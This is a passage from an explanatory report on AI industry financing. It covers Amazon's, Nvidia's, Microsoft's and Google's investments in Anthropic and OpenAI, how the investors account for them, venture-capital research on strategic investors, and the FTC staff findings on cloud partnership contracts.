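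Amazon has a similar but smaller arrangement with Anthropic. It holds $6.2 billion of interest-free Anthropic notes that did not convert into shares because of a 12% cap on its stake. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to collect by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, so the notes could be repaid without cash.

### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

The best-known example of circular financing, Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, mostly did not happen. Under a nonbinding letter of intent the companies signed in September 2025, OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest about $10 billion for each gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently put the company's sales at about $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would therefore have supplied a little under 30% of the money for its own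 chips, and OpenAI would have had to find the rest.

Nvidia and OpenAI never completed a binding agreement. Instead, Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's February 2026 round, alongside Amazon and SoftBank, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reported. Press reports at the time described this as a replacement for the larger plan. Unlike that plan, the investment was not tied to each gigawatt of computing capacity.

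The venture databases correctly did not add the letter's $100 billion to any quarter of 2025. Some tallies of AI spending did include it, and anyone using one should check whether it still does. Nvidia now also supports OpenAI's growth by guaranteeing up to $105 billion of lease and power payments in Ohio. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the tenant fails to pay, and it helps to get data centres built that will need chips.

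### How the investors book their stakes

An investment in an AI lab can raise the investor's profit long before the lab pays anything back. The size of the effect depends on the accounting method, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have reported very different results from similar investments.

Amazon holds most of its Anthropic stake as nonvoting preferred shares and convertible notes. It values the preferred shares at the last price it can observe in a sale of similar shares. When Anthropic sells new shares at a higher price, Amazon raises the value of its own and adds the difference to its profit. Amazon estimates the fair value of the notes every quarter, but it records changes directly in shareholders' equity, so they do not affect profit until the notes convert into shares.

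As a result, Amazon's profit jumps when Anthropic raises money. Amazon said that its $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026 included about $4.5 billion from converting notes and $12.3 billion from the higher price in Anthropic's February round. In the second quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from Anthropic, nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Amazon also recorded $15.9 billion of tax in the first half, mostly because of these gains. After tax at the rate this implies, the second-quarter gain supplied about $41 billion of the quarter's $62.6 billion net income, or two thirds.

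Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake nearly stopped in the third quarter. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic sold no new shares that quarter and that Amazon raised the value of its preferred shares by only $39 million. Amazon's net income fell to $20.7 billion, although its operating income rose slightly. Anthropic's listing should bring the gains back. Amazon was carrying its preferred shares at the equivalent of about $56.40 per common share, and the offer price was $83, so those shares alone would be worth about $44 billion more at that price.

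By the end of September, Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion in notes. The total is more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Anthropic must record the same notes as a liability, and it valued them at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap, since a borrower's valuation of its debt reflects its own creditworthiness, but found no explanation for one that large.

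On its side of the entry, Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion against its profit in the first nine months of 2026, but it paid out no cash. Amazon keeps its gains on unconverted notes out of its profit, so adding the two companies' profits together would count Anthropic's charge as a loss with no matching gain.

Alphabet, Google's parent, also counts rises in the price of its private shares as profit, but it discloses less. In its 2026 filings, it attributes its gains "largely" to "a private company" and does not name Anthropic. All its stakes in private companies together were worth about 31% of its annual revenue, so its Anthropic stake cannot have been worth more than that. In the first three months of 2025, an $8 billion unrealised gain on one private company made up about a fifth of Alphabet's pre-tax profit.

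Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, which is required when an investor has "significant influence" over a company without controlling it. US rules presume such influence when the investor holds at least 20% of the voting shares. Below that level, accountants look for other signs, such as a board seat, a role in policymaking, large transactions between the companies or dependence on the investor's technology. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's $122 billion round would have reduced that to about 23%, unless Microsoft bought enough shares to limit the dilution.

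Under the equity method, Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss but not changes in OpenAI's valuation. If OpenAI loses $10 billion in a quarter, a 27% shareholder records a loss of about $2.7 billion, even if OpenAI's valuation doubles. The stake in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, to $27.7 billion, in the three months to September 2025. In the following quarter it added $7.6 billion, about a fifth of Microsoft's net income. That gain came from the restructuring, which changed Microsoft's share of OpenAI's net assets, and not from a profit at OpenAI.

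The equity method also offsets a little of the recycled revenue. When OpenAI pays Azure a dollar that it cannot cover from its own sales, Microsoft gains a dollar of revenue and, at a 27% stake, records about 27 cents of OpenAI's resulting loss. Amazon does not deduct a share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's losses.

Amazon escapes the test even though Anthropic buys so much from it and Claude depends so heavily on its chips. This is probably mainly because its shares carry no votes and because the method applies to common stock and shares that behave like it. Preferred shares with a prior claim on the company's money usually don't. Now that Anthropic has listed and its strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting common stock, as described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), it is harder for Amazon's auditors to decide whether the method applies.

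### The telecom comparison

Critics often compare these deals with the loans that telecom equipment makers gave their customers around 2000. Lucent, then the largest American maker, had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual sales. New phone and internet companies used this financing to buy Lucent's equipment. Many of them later went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their business.

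One of these customers, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2001. A US appeals court later upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million to Winstar's estate. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report higher sales.

Nothing similar has come to light about the labs' chips. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter, which it would be unlikely to do if it had idle capacity. Amazon's largest AI data centre runs more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic alone, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He has an interest in saying so, but Amazon's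 cloud sales grew 39% in a year, which supports his claim.

The suppliers are also much larger relative to their customers than Lucent was. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. Losing Anthropic would hurt these three companies but not endanger them. The comparison with Lucent does fit Broadcom well, because the figure there was at least 39% and Broadcom is the supplier that accepts notes instead of rent.

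Amazon has invested or promised to invest $83 billion in the two labs, which is about 10% of the company's annual sales but 45% of its cloud sales. The labs' contracts with Amazon total $248 billion, as much as 43% of the $578 billion backlog it reported in September. That backlog grew by $214 billion between March and September, and Anthropic's new contract could account for about half of the increase. The backlog may therefore be weaker evidence of broad demand for Amazon's cloud than its size suggests, because so much of it may come from two customers that Amazon partly owns.

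A lab is safer selling shares to its supplier than borrowing from it, because it doesn't have to repay shareholders if it misses its targets. That removes one cause of the telecom bankruptcies. But Anthropic's minimum payments work much like debt, because it must make them whether or not its customers stay. Shares are riskier than loans for the supplier, because lenders are repaid first if a company fails. If demand for AI fell sharply, Amazon would lose revenue, backlog and the value of its stakes at the same time, and would still own the data centres. It has less spare cash to absorb such a loss than it used to. In the year to September 2026, its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion.

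Heavy use of the chips rebuts the charge that the cloud companies are inventing revenue, but it is little evidence that the labs' customers will pay enough to cover the cost. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic was already using its computing capacity, yet its revenue came to only half of its computing bill.

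## How does a strategic investment differ from an ordinary venture deal?

A venture fund makes money on a startup only if the shares rise in value. A strategic investor can also profit from what it sells to the startup or learns from it. This changes the price it will pay and can make it more or less helpful to the startup than a fund would be. The legal documents are much the same. The *Strategic Venture Capital Handbook*, a guide from the law firm Robinson Bradshaw, describes one core set for both kinds of investor, plus some terms that mainly concern strategic ones.

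### The terms side by side

Many US lawyers start from the templates in NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*. A financing uses five of them: a charter that sets out the rights of the preferred shares, a purchase agreement, an investors' rights agreement, a voting agreement that settles who appoints directors, and an agreement on what happens when a founder wants to sell shares. Recent versions include a procedure for paying in instalments, so this feature doesn't by itself show that a deal is strategic.

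The templates treat the two kinds of investor most differently on access to information. Usually only large shareholders receive a startup's regular accounts, and the startup doesn't have to give those accounts to a competitor, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. NVCA's model investors' rights agreement (2025) doesn't count a financial firm as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of any rival and can't appoint a director there. A fund could therefore own shares in two competing labs and read both sets of accounts. A cloud company that builds its own AI models is exempt only if the lab agrees to name it in an optional sentence. A footnote advises caution with strategic investors "that may in fact compete".

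Under the model charter, a startup needs its preferred shareholders' approval for certain major steps, according to Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*. These normally include selling the company. The preferred shareholders vote as a group, so one investor can block a step only if it owns enough of the shares or has negotiated its own veto.

The table compares typical terms. The entries on money, time and pay draw mainly on *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014).

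| Matter | Venture fund | Strategic investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | Fixed commitments from limited partners | The parent company |
| Time horizon | Ten years, with up to two more | No fixed end, but the parent can stop at any time |
| Return sought | Gain on the shares | Gain on the shares, plus sales, technology or market knowledge |
| Managers' pay | Fees and about a fifth of the profit | Usually a salary, and a bonus tied to the parent's results |
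| Board | The lead investor almost always has a seat | Often no seat |
| Vetoes | Shared with the other preferred shareholders | The same, sometimes with extra vetoes |
| Information | Regular accounts for large shareholders | The same, unless the investor counts as a competitor |
| Exit | Needs a sale or listing to repay its limited partners | Can keep the shares, buy the startup or oppose its sale to a rival |
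| Side contracts | Rare | Common: supply, licensing or distribution |

A strategic investor may not want a board seat, and founders are wary of giving it one. Directors must act in the startup's interest, and corporate investors told Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (*Swimming with Sharks*) that they often stayed off boards to avoid a conflict with their employer's interests. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (Masulis and Nahata, 2013) studied 177 corporate-backed startups that went public between 1996 and 2001. When a venture fund was the lead investor, it had a board seat in more than 99% of cases, compared with about 73% when a corporation was the lead. The typical startup in the study had seven directors, none of whom represented a corporate investor.

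Corporations can invest without a fixed end date, but they often stop sooner than independent funds do. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, found that an average of 2.5 years separated a corporate programme's first and last investments, against 7.1 years for independent funds. Part of the gap arose because many corporate programmes were new, but they also stayed active for a much smaller share of the time available to them. Programmes that invested mainly in the parent's own line of business lasted longer. Xerox closed a venture fund before its planned end even though the fund was very profitable.

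Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* offers a newer explanation for why corporate venture programmes are short-lived. Companies tend to start venture units after their own innovation has declined and close them once it recovers. If hyperscalers do the same, a lab that is doing well could still lose a backer because the backer's own models had improved.

Exit is another likely source of conflict, because a fund wants the highest price for the startup, while a corporate investor may want to buy it. *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* (Benson and Ziedonis, 2010) found that one in five startups bought by 61 leading corporate investors between 1987 and 2003 was already in the buyer's portfolio. Those purchases lost money for the buyers' shareholders, although the same companies did well when they bought other startups. Few companies could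 afford to buy a lab worth a trillion dollars, so this conflict matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic than the terms of supply.

### Why a strategic investor may pay more

Suppose a lab wants to raise $1 billion and everyone agrees that it will be worth $10 billion once it has the money. That figure already allows for risk and a normal return, so a fund will want at least 10% of the company for its $1 billion.

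A cloud provider expects that investing will also bring it $500 million of cloud business it would not otherwise have won. If it keeps 40% of that as profit, the deal is worth an extra $200 million to it, and it can accept a smaller share of the lab:

| Post-money valuation | Provider's share | Value of its shares | Gain or loss on shares | Cloud profit | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
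| $10bn | 10% | $1,000m | None | $200m | $200m |
| $11bn | 9.1% | $909m | −$91m | $200m | $109m |
| $12.5bn | 8% | $800m | −$200m | $200m | None |

At any price between $10 billion and $12.5 billion, the lab gives up less of itself than it would to a fund, and the provider still makes money. In general, the highest valuation a strategic investor can accept without losing money is

*V* × *I* ÷ (*I* − *S*)

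where *V* is what the company is really worth after the round, *I* is the investment and *S* is the extra profit from the side business. If *S* is zero, the formula gives the fund's price. As *S* approaches *I*, the investor can pay almost anything, because the side business alone nearly repays it.

*S* includes only profit that depends on the investment. The lab's contract adds nothing to *S* if the provider could have rented the same chips to someone else at the same price. For example, Amazon would need $10 billion of extra profit on its $50 billion investment in OpenAI to justify a valuation 25% above what a fund would pay. The accompanying $100 billion of cloud orders would yield about $39 billion of profit at Amazon's average cloud margin, so roughly a quarter of those orders would have to be business that Amazon could not have won without investing. That share would be higher after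 allowing for the eight years it takes to earn the profit.

A valuation that only a strategic investor has paid may therefore overstate what the company is worth to anyone else. In the example, the headline valuation would be $12.5 billion, even though every fund valued the company at $10 billion. Existing shareholders might then value their shares 25% higher, although no fund would buy them at that price.

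The provider and the lab negotiate the price of computing as well as the price of the shares. The lab could accept $91 million more in cloud charges in return for the $11 billion valuation. That valuation would look better in a press release, but the lab would be no better off. An outsider who knows only the share price can't rule this out.

A valuation is more trustworthy when investors with no side contract pay the same price as those who have one. GIC and Coatue, for example, led Anthropic's February round, and neither sells it computing. SoftBank paid the same price as Amazon for OpenAI shares, but this is weaker evidence because SoftBank is also OpenAI's business partner.

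Older data shows corporate investors paying more. Gompers and Lerner found that startups had an average pre-money valuation of $28.5 million when a corporate fund invested and $18.1 million when an independent fund did. After adjusting for the startup's age, stage, industry and similar factors, they still found valuations 18% to 30% higher for corporate investments.

But when the startup's business was close to the parent's, the average valuation was $26.9 million, slightly below the corporate average. If side profits explained the premium, it should have been largest in those cases. Gompers and Lerner suggest that companies are better at spotting an overpriced startup in their own field, which would offset their greater willingness to pay. Outside their field, some of the premium may come from inexperience. The data is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it doesn't prove that corporate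 investors reasoned that way.

### Hellmann's theory: complements and rivals

Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, asks when a founder should accept corporate money. No contract can specify how hard an investor will try to help, or prevent every use of the investor's influence for its own benefit. If a contract could specify everything an investor would do, the founder could always take the money and rule out any harmful behaviour in writing.

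Suppose an investor owns 10% of a startup and could introduce it to an important customer. The introduction would take time and favours worth $5 million to the investor and would raise the startup's value by $40 million.

- A venture fund would gain $4 million on its shares, so it wouldn't bother.
- A chip maker that would also earn $10 million from selling the startup more chips would gain $14 million and would gladly help.
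- A rival that would lose $10 million of its own sales would be $6 million worse off before paying for the introduction. It would not help even if helping were free.

In economists' terms, the startup's product is a complement to the chip maker's and a substitute for the rival's. Hellmann concludes that a founder should take money from a strategic investor if the startup's product complements the investor's, and from an independent fund if it is a mild substitute. If it is a strong substitute, the best arrangement is a syndicate in which the independent fund takes the active role and the strategic investor is passive.

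A founder who has turned away a mild rival may still take money from a strong one, because the strong rival may pay a high price for its shares and accept little control. Masulis and Nahata explain that it might agree to such a deal because it has the most to gain from an early view of technology that could make its products obsolete. The founder gets cheap money but risks the rival using what it learns.

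Their data mostly supports the theory. They compared the product codes of startups and corporate investors in a directory of technology companies, and counted an investor as a potential competitor if any of its detailed codes matched one of the startup's. Of 273 investor–startup pairs, 45% were competitors and 52% were complements. Competitors got fewer board seats, even after adjusting for investment size. Startup managers held 30.7% of the board seats where the corporate backers were mainly competitors, and 24.8% where they were mainly complements.

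Competitors also paid more for their shares, on average 49% of the startup's later IPO price, while complementary investors paid 30%. Venture funds in the same startups paid 20% to 24%. A few expensive deals seem to account for much of the difference between the two corporate groups, because the medians were 30% for competitors and 25% for complementary investors. Part of the gap between corporations and funds exists because corporations usually joined in the third or fourth round, when shares cost more.

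### Hyperscalers as both supplier and rival

Hellmann's categories don't fit a hyperscaler neatly. Claude is a complement to Google's cloud and chips, because Google earns money when Claude runs on its hardware. Claude is also a substitute for Gemini, Google's own model. If a bank switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a model customer but may keep the cloud revenue, and its Anthropic shares become slightly more valuable. Whether Google gains overall depends on which cloud serves the bank and how much profit Google makes on each product.

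The same investor can therefore have good reason to help a lab in one way but not another. Google gains if Anthropic rents more Google chips, but it may gain much less from giving Anthropic the newest chips before Google's own researchers have them. Amazon and Microsoft also build models, but theirs are less prominent, so their conflict of interest is probably milder. Nvidia comes closest to being a pure complement to the labs because it makes nearly all its money from hardware, but it too would lose sales if a lab moved more of its work to Google's or Amazon's chips.

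Masulis and Nahata's method would count Google as a competitor because one matching product is enough, however much Google also earns as a supplier. In their theory, such an investor should take a passive role beside an independent lead investor. Anthropic raised money in roughly this way in 2026, with investment firms leading its rounds and its suppliers holding mainly nonvoting stock. OpenAI's March round looks different because Amazon and Nvidia supplied most of the money, though Nvidia's part would conflict less with the theory than Amazon's.

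### When startups take corporate money, and how they do afterwards

A corporation won't normally invest in an invention until it understands it, but an inventor who explains it may be teaching a competitor. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, tested whether this risk prevents deals, using 1,646 young startups that raised money in the 1990s. A corporation was less likely to invest in a startup in its own industry where patents and other intellectual property rights gave weak protection, and more likely to where protection was strong. This fits the theory that founders avoid investors who could copy them, although the data include only completed deals, not offers that founders refused.

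Katila and colleagues followed 701 US technology startups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. About one round in five included a corporate investor. Startups were more likely to accept one when they needed unusually large sums or expensive manufacturing, when trade secrets protected their technology well, and when they had already completed several rounds. The need for money had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in round size raised the probability of a corporate investor by 10%, compared with 4% for manufacturing needs, 4% for later rounds and 2% for trade-secret protection.

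Patent protection made no clear difference in Katila and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Dushnitsky and Shaver. But the study grouped corporate investors from the startup's own industry with those from other industries. If patents matter mainly when the investor could copy the product, combining the groups would make the effect harder to detect.

The labs fit the finding about money closely, since few startups have needed so much, but they fit the findings on protection less well. A lab's most valuable secrets are its training methods and its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Secrecy protects both better than patents do, but the weights have to run on the cloud provider's machines, so the lab must rely on contracts and technical safeguards to keep the weights from a company that may be building a competing model.

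Startups that accept corporate money don't seem to suffer for it on average. Gompers and Lerner examined 32,364 investments made from 1983 to 1994 and checked in 1998 what had happened to the startups:

| Type of investment | Startup listed | Startup acquired | Startup liquidated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate, with strategic fit | 39.3% | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| All corporate | 35.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
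| Independent fund | 30.6% | 30.3% | 18.7% |

A corporate investment had strategic fit if the startup worked directly in one of the parent's lines of business. After adjusting for the startups' other characteristics, only corporate investments with strategic fit did better than the rest. Almost the same share of these investments ended in a listing or acquisition (60.8%) as of independent funds' investments (60.9%), so corporate backing may have affected how startups exited more than whether they did. But listings usually earn investors more than acquisitions, and the advantage remained when Gompers and Lerner counted as successes only listings, planned listings and acquisitions for at least twice the earlier valuation.

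Chemmanur and colleagues studied innovation instead. Their main sample was 2,129 venture-backed startups that went public between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had a corporate investor. Those 462 produced 26.9% more patents than the others in the three years before going public and 44.9% more in the four years starting with the year they went public. Other inventors also cited their patents more often. The corporate-backed startups were also younger and less profitable.

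Chemmanur and colleagues tested whether corporations had simply chosen more inventive startups. They compared similar startups, then followed a much larger group that included ones that never listed. Startups whose first money came from a corporation were no more inventive at that point than those funded by independent investors, but they became more inventive over the next five years. This suggests that corporate backing helped, although corporations may still have seen promise that the data doesn't capture.

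Corporate investors seem to wait longer than venture funds before giving up on a struggling startup. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that an investor with strategic aims finds it harder to carry out a threat to end a failing project, which weakens the pressure on the founder. Unlike a venture fund, a corporation can also benefit from a startup that fails. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, finds that parent companies go on to cite failed startups' patents and explore related technology, especially in fields that were new to them.

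### Do these findings apply to investments of tens of billions?

Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI is more than ten thousand times the average round in Katila and colleagues' data, which was about $4 million. The percentage stakes are closer. Corporate investors in Masulis and Nahata's sample held an average of 12% of a startup if they had a board seat and 8% if they didn't. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic when it listed.

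The difference in dollars changes what the investor cares about. If a corporation paid $4 million to learn about a new technology, the shares were almost incidental. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $161 billion at the offer price, so a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion. A hyperscaler therefore has a much stronger reason not to harm its lab than the rivals in the older studies had. The finding that corporations tolerate failure also may not carry over, because an investor with $50 billion at stake will find it harder to be patient than one with $4 million.

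The success rates and patent counts are the least useful results for judging the labs. They are averages over hundreds or thousands of startups, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. Two of the studies rely mainly on startups that went public, which leaves out many that a corporate investor might have harmed. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation at companies that keep their best methods secret.

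Hellmann's reasoning about incentives carries over better because it doesn't depend on deal size, but it assumes that the founder can choose an independent fund instead. That was realistic for most startups in the older studies. A venture fund also invested in 84% of the rounds with a corporate investor that Katila and colleagues recorded. Anthropic had a similar choice in 2026, but the investment firms that led its rounds could replace a hyperscaler's money but not its data centres.

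## What rights have cloud providers and chip makers obtained in the labs?

Much of what is publicly known about the early contracts comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC ordered all five companies to supply information in January 2024, and the report draws on what the staff had received by that September, plus public information up to January 2025.

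To protect trade secrets, the staff removed names and blacked out many passages, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a term, but not which one. If the staff found a term in "multiple" partnerships, at least one of Anthropic's must have contained it, because only one of the three partnerships was OpenAI's.

### What the FTC staff found

All three partnerships let the cloud company gain if the lab became more valuable. Amazon and Google held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. In more than one partnership, the cloud company also received a share of the lab's revenue. Press reports suggested that this included sales through the lab's own API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A share of API sales brings the investor money even if the lab makes a loss and the customer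 never uses the investor's cloud. Some internal documents described an eventual takeover of the lab as possible, though some of the companies were less receptive to the idea.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice lets an investor object or change its own plans before customers and competitors know, though neither right is a veto. The staff noted that investors had used these rights to differing degrees.

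Some contracts restricted how a lab could sell its models. At least one required the lab to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good and as new as those it sold directly. The lab therefore couldn't start selling a new model before the investor's cloud could offer it, or reserve the best version for its own customers. One cloud company had sought equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and salespeople's commissions.

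The documents help explain why the investors wanted the labs to spend much of the money on their clouds. At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but documents from more than one company linked the two. One company's list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment. One company also noted that it risked little, because it could rent the same equipment to someone else or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

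Access to technology is probably the most sensitive issue for a lab that competes with its investor. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test it or sell products based on it. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one company planned to train its own models on the lab's outputs. At least one partnership let employees of each company work inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

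The cloud companies also learned about the labs' business. At least one could see how many customers used the lab's own API, and one received weekly revenue trends. Knowing a lab's plans also helps a cloud company decide which chips to design and where to build data centres. One company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for these decisions.

In return, the labs received engineering help, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. They also influenced the design of new chips. Anthropic, for example, works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future versions of Trainium. The collaboration helps both companies but ties Anthropic's software more closely to Amazon's hardware.

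### The commissioners' objections

All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the report, but two objected to its fifth section, which covers possible effects on competition. In that section, the staff suggested that cloud companies might limit other labs' access to computing, that labs might find it harder to change suppliers, and that investors might use a lab's confidential information to build competing products.

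Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. He argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about those partnerships. The staff had conceded that an analysis of competition was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or to read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he supported publishing the contract terms and wanted the FTC to ensure that big technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat.

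The other objector, Holyoak (2025), shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and labs include design requirements that restrict what users can say.

Ferguson's objection is fair when applied to the predictions, but it doesn't weaken the findings on what the contracts contained, which came from the companies' own documents. He became the FTC's chair three days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance remained uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

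The report's age is a bigger problem than its fifth section. The staff gathered its evidence before cloud and chip companies had invested most of the money they have now put into the labs, and Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten their agreement.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI's sole use and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The two companies reaffirmed the cloud exclusivity in January 2023 but loosened it in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. OpenAI could then buy such capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft had declined to supply it.

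Microsoft has not had a voting seat of its own on OpenAI's board. After the board dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft obtained an observer seat, which lets the holder attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, but continued to receive information from OpenAI. FTC staff also noted that one director had served on both companies' boards for more than three years. That director, the investor Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

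In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, replacing its investors' old claims with new ones. Microsoft's claim on profits, which had been capped at $92 billion, became a stake of about 27% in an ordinary share structure, worth roughly $135 billion at the time. The stake does not let Microsoft choose the board, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

The two companies changed their commercial terms at the same time, and again in April 2026. The table is based on their joint announcements and GeekWire's account of what Microsoft gave up in October 2025.

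| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where OpenAI buys computing | Azure only, then a right of first refusal for Microsoft | Anywhere, with $250bn promised to Azure | Azure remains the main cloud |
| Where OpenAI sells | API only through Azure and OpenAI itself | API still exclusive to Azure; other products on any cloud | Any product on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
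| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, but not for AGI | Until 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Contract until 2030 | Until a panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI has built |

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology from before OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. If the board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2025, Microsoft could have kept using older models in its Copilot assistant but would have had no right to the new one. This gave a small nonprofit board unusual power over a very large investor, although a declaration would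 probably have led to a lawsuit.

The October 2025 agreement removed most of that power. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. Even then, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. It would lose only its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to end by 2030 anyway. The April amendment then made the revenue share independent of technical progress and ended the exclusivity, so a declaration of AGI would now change little between the two companies.

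Microsoft gave up most of its control over where OpenAI buys computing and sells its models, and in exchange its remaining rights became more certain. OpenAI gained more independence than Microsoft did, because OpenAI can now get chips and customers elsewhere. But Microsoft is well protected if the two companies fall out. It already has a licence to use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can't put much pressure on it by threatening to withhold them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

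Since October 2025, Microsoft has also been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, whereas the earlier terms had barred it from doing so on its own. The change makes it more of a competitor to OpenAI while it still has access to OpenAI's models.

### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI would have been difficult under Microsoft's terms from before October 2025. Those terms gave Microsoft a right of first refusal and, as GeekWire notes, prevented OpenAI from developing products jointly with other companies. The deal still had to avoid infringing the exclusive rights Microsoft kept after that date.

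At that point Azure had exclusive rights to "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which a customer's software sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the connection then ends. Amazon and OpenAI therefore agreed to build a service for Amazon's cloud that is "stateful", meaning that it remembers earlier work across many requests. An AI agent that spends a week on a project needs this memory. Since the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI can sell either kind of access on any cloud, so the distinction matters much less.

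Amazon also became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies building and managing teams of AI agents, though OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself. In February OpenAI was still running Frontier on Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue included sales through other clouds. If a customer bought Frontier through Amazon, Microsoft would therefore have earned money from both the hosting and the sale.

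OpenAI's two-gigawatt Trainium commitment covers Trainium3 chips and their successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. OpenAI can still use other companies' chips under the agreement. But engineers have to adapt a model's software to each type of chip, and the FTC staff warned that moving between specialised AI chips can take a long time. OpenAI may therefore find it harder to leave Amazon in 2030 than the contract alone would suggest.

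Amazon and OpenAI will also develop customised models for Amazon's products. Amazon's developers can adapt OpenAI's models for applications and agents that serve Amazon's customers, alongside its in-house Nova models. Amazon did not say in its announcement whether it may use the outputs of OpenAI's models to train Nova. This matters because at least one cloud company in the FTC study had planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

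Amazon has paid $15 billion for about 1.8% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation, and the full $50 billion would buy about 5.9%. Neither company announced a board seat for Amazon. Stakes of this size give Amazon little influence over a shareholder vote, so its leverage comes mainly from its contracts.

One of those contracts links Amazon's investment in OpenAI to their commercial partnership. If the companies' collaboration agreement ends, so does Amazon's commitment to invest any unpaid part of the remaining $35 billion. OpenAI could therefore lose money for its next data centre because of a dispute over a product. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is, because Amazon has not published the collaboration agreement and has redacted from the investment contract the events that would end its obligation and the definition of a serious breach. Either company can ask a court to make the other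 carry out the investment contract, which gives OpenAI some protection if Amazon simply changes its mind.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI does not appear to have an AGI clause like Microsoft's. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI, although some journalists had guessed that the redacted milestone for the $35 billion was AGI.

### Nvidia's stakes in both labs

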